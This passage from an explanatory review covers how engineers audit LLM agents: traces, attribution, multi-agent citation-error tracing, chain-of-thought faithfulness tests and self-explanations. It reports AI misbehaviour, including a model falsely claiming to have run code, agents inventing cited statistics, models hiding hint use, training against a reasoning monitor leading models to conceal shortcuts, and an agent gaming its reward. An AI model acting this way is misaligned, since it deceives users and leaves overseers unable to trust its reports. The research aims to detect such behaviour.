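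Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, let an auditor choose what to explain. For a cancelled flight booking, the auditor might ask which policy allowed the cancellation or where the agent got the booking number. Small outside models compare the agent's action with an alternative and rank the earlier steps using gradients and similarity to the auditor's question. Each small model needs three passes, compared with an average of 41 for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. A system combining three such models found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, while the best large model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found it for 60.4%.

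"Correct" here means the source matched an annotation made by a language model and checked by people. In another test, some outside models matched the annotations better than the model that had taken the action did. This suggests the benchmark rewards finding a reasonable basis for an action more than finding its cause. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues say their method does not establish causes inside the acting model.

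To measure a page's full effect, the engineer would have to return to the moment the agent received it, remove it and let the agent continue. *TRACER* (2026) does something similar to decide how much of each tool's output an agent should keep. It restarts the agent from a saved point, once with a tool's output shortened and once with the full output, and compares the cost of everything that follows. It repeats each pair of runs three times with matched random choices to reduce differences caused by chance. *TRACER* also trained a model to predict these effects without replaying the agent, and the model predicted the direction of the effect correctly 84% of the time. Replaying a web agent is harder because pages change between runs and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

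## What does a record of the agent's steps explain?

An engineer can replay a run only if the system recorded it. That record, the trace, lists the queries, tool calls, tool results and model outputs in order. In a system with several agents, it also includes the messages between them. Suppose the HR agent's search tool returns only titles, so the agent has to open a document to read it. The trace of the leave question might look like this:

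| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Question received | "I have worked here for 14 months. Can I carry unused leave over into next year?" |
| 09:14:04 | Search run | "annual leave carry-over" |
| 09:14:04 | Titles returned | P1 Leave policy, January 2026; P2 Leave policy, January 2023; P3 Staff FAQ |
| 09:14:06 | Document opened | P3: "Can I carry over leave? Yes, up to 5 days." |
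| 09:14:09 | Answer sent | "Yes, up to 5 days [P3]" |

### What a trace can establish

The agent ran one search and opened one document. It never opened P1, so it had none of the current policy's text in its context when it answered. P1 is the only document with the 12-month condition, which the answer leaves out. An engineer could start by making the agent open official policies before FAQs.

The trace does not show why the agent chose the FAQ. The FAQ's title may have seemed closest to an employee's question, or the model may tend to choose FAQs. The trace also does not show whether the 5 days came from the FAQ or from the model's weights. The trace gives firmer evidence about what the agent did not use, because text that never reached the model can't have influenced this answer.

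If a log records only the address of a page that a system opened, readers can wrongly assume that the system read the whole page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source research systems in which several agents pass material to one another. In one of them, MS-Agent, a small model reads at most 50,000 characters of a long web page and passes on a summary and some excerpts. Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate code for each system to work out what each agent had received and produced.

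### The log and the agent's own account

A trace contains an entry for each time the harness runs a tool, along with whatever the model writes. If the HR agent wrote "I checked the current policy", the trace would contain that sentence but no entry for opening P1. The missing entry is much better evidence of what happened than the sentence.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, 2025) reports that an OpenAI model with no tool for running code often claimed to have run Python programs. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When challenged about a wrong result, it sometimes invented further details, such as a mistake in copying the number. Someone who read only the answer could easily believe these claims, but a log with no tool calls shows that the model ran no code.

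A related mismatch appeared in Alpha Arena, a competition in which language models traded in live markets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TriEx* that the models' explanations often differed from their trades.

Citations can also give a false impression of what an agent has read. In AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, the agent that writes the final report can request a list of verified web addresses with their titles, so it can cite a page after seeing only its title. One AI-Q report cited a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety, and added points that were in none of the material the writing agent had received. Some of these points did appear on the cited page, and Hirsch and colleagues suggest that they came from the model's existing knowledge. Those points would have looked properly sourced to anyone who compared the sentence with the page. The researchers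 found the problem only by comparing the sentence with the agent's recorded inputs.

### Diagnosing a run of many steps

Each action an agent takes changes the input to the next, so a high attribution score for a phrase in the user's request does not show where the run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation has to show why the agent chose an action at a given step over the available alternatives.

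They tested a trace-based approach on 50 airline customer-service tasks, using o4-mini, and 33 web research tasks, using GPT-4.1. A GPT-5 judge reviewed each trace without information about whether the agent had succeeded. It flagged problems in six categories, including incorrect tool use, poor tool choice and losing track of the task's state.

In the airline tasks, the judge found inconsistent state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for this problem and 73.5% of the others. According to the abstract, the problem "reduces success probability by 49%", which is a relative reduction; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. This is only a correlation, based on 16 flagged runs, and harder tasks could cause both poor tracking and failure. One table also lists 28 successful runs, while the rates in the other tables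 imply 31.

In the web tasks, the judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful runs, which are too few for a reliable comparison.

Chaduvula and colleagues then tried a conventional attribution method on the airline results. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no labels, one per category, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and calculated Shapley values for the labels. The most influential labels included state tracking, following the user's intent, and using tools correctly. But the judge had flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents could recover from those mistakes.

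These scores describe a pattern across 50 runs. They could not have identified the step at which one booking went wrong, because the six labels contain no information about the order of events. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against attribution than the argument about changing inputs. The trace-based diagnoses depend on the judge being right, and Chaduvula and colleagues leave human checks to future work. The diagnoses also do not explain how execution traces causally influence behaviour, which Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, ask of explanations for such systems.

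### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Deep research systems usually have a search component that finds and condenses pages, researcher agents that write notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because facts and citations can change each time one agent passes them to another. Their method checks each agent's output only against the input that agent received.

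Suppose the HR system has a researcher that takes notes on the documents and an orchestrator that writes the answer from those notes. The four types of error would look like this:

| Error | Researcher's note | Orchestrator's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Staff may carry over up to 5 days [P1]. | You can carry over 8 days [P1]. |
| Uncited input reliance | Staff must use the days by March. | Use the days by March [P1]. |
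| Uncited output | Carry-over requires 12 months of service [P1]. | You need 12 months of service. |
| Insufficient citations | The limit is 5 days [P3]. The rule applies after 12 months [P1]. | After 12 months, you can carry over 5 days [P3]. |

To classify a sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) copies every passage in the agent's input that supports it. Software checks that the copies are exact, and the judge decides whether the passages together fully support the sentence. If they do not, the error is a hallucination. Otherwise, the software removes the uncited passages, and the judge checks for support again. If the remaining passages do not fully support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.

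The last two checks concern the sentence's own citations. A sentence without citations counts as uncited output. For a sentence with citations, the software keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If the remaining passages don't support the sentence, it has insufficient citations. This strict rule would report an error if the researcher had cited both P1 and P3 for the 5-day limit and the orchestrator cited only P3, even though P3 is enough.

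The method traces mistakes in a finished report, starting with sentences that their cited pages do not support. It tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator passes, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. These are the results for AI-Q:

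| Part of AI-Q | Sampled output with mistakes | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Search tool's written answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Planner | 22.0% | None |
| Search snippets | 3.8% | None |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but received much less of the blame. One reason is that many of its notes never reach the report. The other is that the search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, only the orchestrator is blamed. The orchestrator is also blamed if it uses a note that the researcher failed to cite. The 84.7% is better read as the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, since earlier mistakes may also have affected some of those sentences.

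About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of final errors and the agent that drafts the report for the rest. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited internal notes by codes such as "[Note: 02e74b]", which mean nothing to a reader. In the third system, TrajectoryKit, the method traced every error to the orchestrator, and 95% of them were hallucinations. Typically, the orchestrator invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

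TrajectoryKit used the same 20-billion-parameter model in every role, while the other two used stronger models for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, but they did not test it by swapping models within a system.

Tracing is most useful when later agents accurately pass on an earlier mistake. AI-Q's search tool once wrote that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with allies and civilian groups, but none of the retrieved pages supported this. The researcher agent repeated the claim and cited real articles, and the orchestrator correctly summarized the researcher's note. Both agents passed the tests applied to them, so the method traced the error to the search tool.

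The method makes mistakes. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdict matched the human verdict 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two annotators judged the sentences, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and a third settled their disagreements. The method and the annotators chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. The researchers did not run this check on the other two systems.

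They then tried two simple fixes separately on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original search snippets. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
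| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both fixes raised recall by about 5 percentage points without lowering report quality. Each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of the gain. The added instruction reduced sentences with no citation from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error must have become a larger share.

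The method finds where support was lost, but like other checks of support, it does not test what caused the model to write a sentence.

### What agents say, believe and do

A developer can also make an agent record its reasons and beliefs at every step. Wang and colleagues did this with six language models playing Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, the model wrote a short reason and filled in a structured record of its decision. It also kept ratings of its opponents, from 0 to 1, on traits such as aggressiveness. The trace stored all of this alongside the move and facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning.

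The same six models also audited the recorded traces. They classed a reason as "rationalized" if it contained contradictions, gave an implausible justification or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision. Before any shared cards were dealt, 31% of reasons were classed as rationalized. The rate rose to 61% after the first shared cards and was 64–65% in the last two rounds. It was 77% for risky moves and 38% for other moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

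The audits are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they measure how well a reason fits the move and the game. They could give a bad rating to a model that misjudged its odds and reported its thinking honestly, and a good rating to one that ignored the odds but quoted them correctly. A separate rule-based check classed the reasons for all 278 risky moves as rationalized, so it may have been penalizing the moves themselves. The auditors were also less reliable after the first shared cards appeared, which may explain part of the rise.

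Wang and colleagues got better evidence of cause from a further experiment, in which they changed one rating in an opponent's profile, left the rest of the situation alone and had the model choose again. The change was large enough to move a rating of 0.5 to about 0.92 or 0.08. With 50 reruns per model and direction, it altered 26–27% of decisions, and the shifts went in the expected direction 88–89% of the time. The recorded beliefs therefore did influence play. The test was possible because the profiles were part of each model's input, so it can't be used on a belief that the model never writes down.

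### Questions about purpose

People who ask why an agent did something often want to know its purpose. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes several levels of such questions: why the agent chose an action, why it followed a particular plan, and why it gave one aim priority over another. With the HR agent, someone might ask why it opened the FAQ, why it stopped after one document, and why it preferred a short answer to a complete one.

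One way to answer is to infer purposes from many recorded runs. The method that Montese describes builds a graph of the situations an agent encounters. The probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s* and ends up in situation *s′* is

$$P(s', a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first factor reflects the agent's choice, and the second reflects how its environment responds. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a goal gives a score for the agent's intention to reach it. For a self-driving car that brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the method might give a high score for the intention to avoid collisions.

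If the HR agent opened the current policy in 95 of 100 logged runs, it would get a high score for intending to consult that policy. But the score would also be high if the search tool always listed the policy first and the agent opened whatever came first. Montese acknowledges that the score mixes an agent's intention with how easy the outcome is to achieve, and is working on comparing it with the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to achieve that outcome.

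Language models may make such questions harder to answer. Montese argues that training a model to predict the next word, instead of teaching it what language means, makes the causal links between its inputs and outputs less reliable. Montese also asks whether reliable explanations are always possible. Montese, Alvarez-Napagao and Gimenez-Abalos argue that some ways of building agents with language models may limit which questions about the agents' behaviour anyone can answer reliably. They also object to using language models to generate explanations, which they believe is "polluting the definition of explanation".

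The argument from training is not enough by itself, because a model trained to predict words can still respond to its inputs in regular ways, as the changes to the poker profiles showed. The argument from design is stronger. Some older kinds of agent store their goals as separate data and consult them before acting, so an engineer can look up the goal behind an action. The HR agent, by contrast, has only text in its context, perhaps including an instruction to reply in one line. If the engineer deleted that instruction, ran the agent again and saw it also open P1, she would know that the instruction had made the agent stop searching early, but not whether the agent had been trying to be brief.

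## Does the reasoning written before an answer show why it was given?

The trace of the leave question did not show why the agent opened the FAQ or where it got the 5-day figure. Many current models write a chain of thought before they act or answer, and this seems to supply both the reason and the source. Just before answering, the HR agent might write: "The FAQ allows staff to carry over up to 5 days. She has worked here for 14 months, so the answer is yes."

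Such reasoning has a better claim to explain the answer than an account requested afterwards, because the model has it in context when it writes the answer. Given a context *C*, which here includes the question, the model writes reasoning *r* and then an answer *a*:

$$r \sim p(\cdot \mid C) \qquad a \sim p(\cdot \mid C, r)$$

The model writes the reasoning *r* before the answer *a*, so *r* can influence *a*, unlike an explanation written afterward. But the model can also take the 5 days directly from the FAQ in *C*, or from its weights, regardless of what it wrote in *r*. Other factors also influence *r* itself, and the model may not mention them there.

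### Computation without words

Models do a good deal of work that they never write down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer without writing out any reasoning, but inserted meaningless filler, such as a list of animal names, before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. The tasks were multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in computer code. Many of the 13 frontier models tested did better with filler than without it, by up to 13 percentage points.

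The filler text apparently let the models do computation that a reader could not follow. That may not explain every gain, since on one multiplication test the filler helped even when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while it processed the filler. The gains were also smaller than those from ordinary written reasoning.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but in their written reasoning the models gave other reasons for those answers.

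In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) had each of 12 open-weight models answer 498 questions, then answer them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
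| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its score well. The hints that models acknowledged least often are also the most like ordinary conversation. An employee who adds "my manager says it's 5 days" might change the HR agent's answer without any sign of it in the reasoning.

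The hint may not have caused all of the switches. When Young moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text, the models switched to it 186 times. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, then in more than a quarter of them there would have been no influence from the hint to mention in the reasoning.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models with the same six types of hint. Young reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. A second scoring method, which accepted any matching phrase such as "the professor said" and sent only the remaining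 cases to judges, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. A model that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass this looser test, but its reasoning could still mislead a reader about what decided the answer.

Hint tests may become less useful as models improve, because they rely on models being misled by a bad cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found, without planting hints, that frontier models argued for "yes" on both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of the two arguments can't be an honest account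 of how the model compares X with Y.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from tool results, but most hint tests put the cue in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They tested 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions where people's values or expertise differ. One question involved a county board voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model also received material revealing the user's leanings, such as a profile, emails or Slack messages. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as a tool result.

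The researchers required more than a mention of the preference. The reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to it. From this they calculated how often a model adopted the preference silently:

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{share following the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that state the intention})$$

If half the answers follow the user's preference, and the intention to do so appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the preference without that intention appearing in the reasoning.

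All 15 models stated the intention less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points more common with tool results. Models also stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or messages than when they read a summary of it.

These figures may overstate silent adoption. Each question had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining matches could still be coincidences. If tool results had less influence on the models' answers, more of the matches would be coincidences, and reasoning that left out the preference would be accurate in those cases. The researchers also wrote the tool call, so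 the models did not choose to look anything up.

Agents can be told to name their sources in their reasoning and state how each one shaped the answer. This instruction narrowed the gap in silent adoption between user messages and tool results in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted preferences from the user's message more often. The instruction reduced silent adoption from tool results in GLM 5.2 and both DeepSeek V4 models. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning had little effect.

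Reading the reasoning also did little to help an outside checker, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge which answers a model had tailored to the user. Given a tailored and an untailored answer, it would rank them correctly 71–73% of the time. Seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy by 1 to 2 points when the user's preference was in their message, but brought no clear improvement when the preference came from a tool.

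### Reasoning that never reaches the user

Users of commercial products often see only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so they may miss something the model wrote. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt asked them only to select an option, so many may have left out the hint to be brief. Either way, the omission matters to the reader. A summary could preserve more than a short answer does, but whoever or whatever writes it decides which reasons to keep. If the HR agent reasoned "The FAQ is the shortest document, so I'll use that" and the summary read "Checked company guidance on leave", the employee would not learn why the agent had skipped the policy.

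### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to find causes of an answer that the written reasoning leaves out. They can also test whether the reasoning affected the answer by changing the reasoning and having the model answer again. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

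*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied three such tests to 16 frontier models: removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time, giving the model only one sentence, and shuffling the sentences. If a model works through its steps to reach an answer, removing one should often change the answer, and one step alone should seldom be enough to produce it. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended more on their steps. Having a reasoning mode did not guarantee this. When Grok-4's reasoning mode judged whether a text was positive or negative, removing a sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time.

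That task is easy enough to do without reasoning, so the low figure is not surprising. Removing single sentences has the same weakness as removing single documents, since another sentence may repeat the fact. Even if the engineer deletes every mention of the 5 days from the HR agent's reasoning, the model can still read the rule in the FAQ, which remains in the context. To learn whether an agent depended on a fact in its reasoning, she would have to remove the fact from the documents too.

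Inserting a mistake into the reasoning can also give a result that is hard to interpret. Suppose the engineer changes "5 days" to "8 days" and the agent still answers "5". The agent may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning and corrected the mistake because it conflicted with the FAQ. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstood such changes, though changes of style affected them and interventions significantly affected how efficiently they reasoned. A model that corrects its reasoning is using it, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the reasoning had no role in producing the answer. A changed answer is more informative, because the edit must have had some effect.

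### When a task needs written reasoning

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for chain of thought as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chain of thought can mislead readers and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability".

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves many parts at once, and any account of it in sentences must leave things out. On questions that required several steps, many of the texts counted as unfaithful by the hint test were faithful according to other tests, more than half of them in some models. When models had a larger budget for reasoning, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

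Their distinction is sound, but it helps the reader only if the omitted causes are minor. If the HR agent's reasoning leaves out an instruction to keep replies short, the employee has an incomplete account of why she got a one-line answer. But the reasoning could mislead her about the rule, even if every sentence in it is true, if it omits that the agent chose "yes" because her message mentioned her manager.

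Other researchers defend written reasoning, arguing that models sometimes need it. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues (2025) accept that it may be unfaithful in simple cases but argue that models often need it for complex problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) for the related finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The filler experiment gives this view some support, because unwritten computation could not match the performance of written reasoning.

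Two results count against relying too heavily on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning taught models to reason in an abstract language that people can't interpret, so even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may not need to use readable English. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who examined a model's internal activity and found that it can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

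The argument from difficulty also covers only part of what people want explained. To calculate leave under three policies for an employee who changed from full-time to part-time twice, a model may well need to write down the intermediate figures, and changing one of them would probably change the total. But trusting the FAQ over the policy, or deferring to a manager's opinion, takes very little computation. The model could calculate openly and correctly from a rule it had chosen for reasons it never wrote down. This may explain why both sides have good evidence. Hint tests mostly examine small influences on a choice, while the defenders mostly focus on long chains of work.

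Reasoning can also be useful without being complete. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations a model wrote for users helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, and that its reasoning texts did too.

### Does a search agent's reasoning match its search?

A search agent writes reasoning at several points, and each piece can be compared with what comes before or after it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three such comparisons. For the leave question, they would ask:

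- whether the query "annual leave carry-over" follows from a need the agent had just described;
- whether its next thoughts make proper use of the documents it found;
- whether its last thoughts support the answer, "up to 5 days".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For the third, software checked whether the answer's words appeared in the last block of reasoning. These are results for agents with about 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA:

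| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents got similar numbers of questions right, but their reasoning was very different. The version of Search-R1 in the second row often wrote its next query without discussing the previous results, and it tended to keep searching until it reached its limit and had to answer. Its accuracy did not suffer. Models that answered HotpotQA questions without searching got only 18.3% right, so the agent presumably used the documents, but its reasoning contained little record of this.

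An agent that post-rationalizes its answer could pass all three of these comparisons, because they test whether pieces of text agree, not whether one caused another. Khan and Bhuyan note that an agent can describe its search honestly and still credit the wrong source for its answer.

Zhou and colleagues also built VERITAS, a training method that rewards an agent for better agreement as well as for correct answers. One version rewarded good use of search results, with a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. With this version, the share of reasoning that properly used the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7% over seven question sets, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The first gain is less certain than it looks, because the model that measured it also gave the rewards during training. In a separate check, that model's scores matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples, but an agent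 can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes during training.

When Zhou and colleagues applied the new reward from the start instead of phasing it in, the agent's score for using search results reached 76.6%, but its accuracy was only 43.3%. They concluded that the agent had learned to game the reward.

### When training changes what models write

Rewarding or penalizing reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does. In a study by Chen and colleagues, models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases, according to Young. Baherwani and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning led it to conceal its cheating.

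Google found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, so a reader who saw only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

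If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the beginning. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

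VERITAS rewards the agent for discussing its evidence instead of penalizing it for admitting to something. But the reward still depends on what the agent writes, so an HR agent trained this way could learn to add "The FAQ confirms this" before every answer, whether or not the FAQ affected it. To rule that out, the engineer would have to change the FAQ and see whether the answer changes too.

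## What do you learn by asking the agent to explain its answer?

The employee could ask the HR agent why it told her yes instead of checking the citations and logs. She needs no tools or expertise to get this self-explanation, but what she learns depends on what she asks for and whether anyone tests the reply.

### Four kinds of request

Suppose the agent had all three leave documents in its context and answered "Yes, up to 5 days [P3]".

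| Request | Sample prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Give your reasons | "Why did you tell me I can carry over leave?" | "You have worked here for more than 12 months, so you qualify." |
| Name what mattered | "Rank the three things that most influenced your answer. Choose from: P1, P2, P3, my length of service, the wording of my question." | "1. Length of service. 2. P1. 3. P3." |
| Say what would have changed the answer | "What is the smallest change to my question that would have made you say no?" | "Changing 14 months to 10 months." |
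| Report departures from instructions | "List your instructions. For each one, say whether your answer followed it, and give evidence." | "Describe conflicts between documents: not followed. P2 says that unused leave expires." |

Researchers have used similar prompts. In *Explaining LLM-based Question Answering via the self-interpretations of a model*, Garigliotti asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, "Why do you think that this is the answer to the question?" In another version, he asked what it would have answered if the passages had been in a different order. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used the fourth kind of question, asking models whether their last response contained inaccurate statements or left out key facts.

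Some replies are much easier to test than others. "Company policy allows it" would fit almost any run of the agent, but "Changing 14 months to 10 months" is a prediction that an engineer can check by making that change.

### How the model writes the reply

When the employee asks why, the harness adds her question to the end of the conversation and calls the model again. The model continues the text as before, except that its own answer is now part of the context. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the two steps as

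$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y) \qquad Z = g_\theta(X, Y, U_Z)$$

*X* is the prompt, *Y* the answer, *Z* the explanation and *θ* the model's weights. The *U* terms cover everything else that affects each step, such as the model's habits and random choices. Because *Y* is an input to the second step, the model can post-rationalize a reason just as it can a citation. For the leave question, it can combine "14 months" from the question, "after 12 months" from P1 and "Yes" from its own answer into a sensible reason. Another model given the same text could do this too.

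A model can also explain an answer it never chose. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fixed the answer to be explained, although the model had chosen a different one on some questions. The paper warns against treating these forced justifications as reports of a decision. An engineer could try this on the HR agent by replacing its answer with "No [P2]" and asking why. If the agent defended "no" just as fluently, she would have good reason to trust its defence of "yes" less.

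A model explaining its answer may have more information than the text alone. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model can use attention to draw on its internal activations from when it wrote the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. Experiments on introspection test whether models make any use of these earlier activations.

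The timing of the request for an explanation also matters. Garigliotti put his "why" question in the same prompt as the original question, and this sometimes changed the answers. With one worked example and three passages in random order, GPT-3.5 found 45% of the correct answers when he did not ask for an explanation, 56% when he asked why, and 61% when he asked about the order of the passages. In some other settings the score fell slightly. He used only 60 questions, so chance may explain part of these differences, and he did not test whether the explanations were faithful. An engineer who wants to understand an existing answer can avoid changing it by asking for the explanation afterwards.

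### Changing the input to test a reason

Suppose the agent says, "You have worked here for 14 months. That is above the 12-month minimum, and it decided my answer." The engineer changes "14 months" to "10 months" in the question, keeps the documents the same and runs the agent again. If the agent now says no, its explanation passes this test. If it still says "Yes, up to 5 days [P3]", the explanation was unfaithful. The FAQ doesn't mention a minimum, so an agent that followed it would say yes regardless of how long the person had worked there.

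She should also try 13 months, which shouldn't change the answer. If the agent says no at 13 months too, it may be reacting to the edit or to shorter service in general rather than applying the 12-month rule. As in other counterfactual tests, she needs to run each version several times.

These reruns test whether a factor was necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. A factor can also be sufficient, meaning that the answer stays the same when the other details are removed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both. For a model *M*, an input *x* and an original answer *y*, the scores for a factor *f* over *n* reruns are

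$$\text{necessity}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[M(x_{-f}) \neq y] \qquad \text{sufficiency}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[M(x_{+f}) = y]$$

In *x₋f*, only the factor is changed, while *x₊f* keeps the factor and removes the other changeable details. The researchers reran each three times. If changing the length of service altered the HR agent's answer in two of three reruns, the necessity of that factor would be 0.67.

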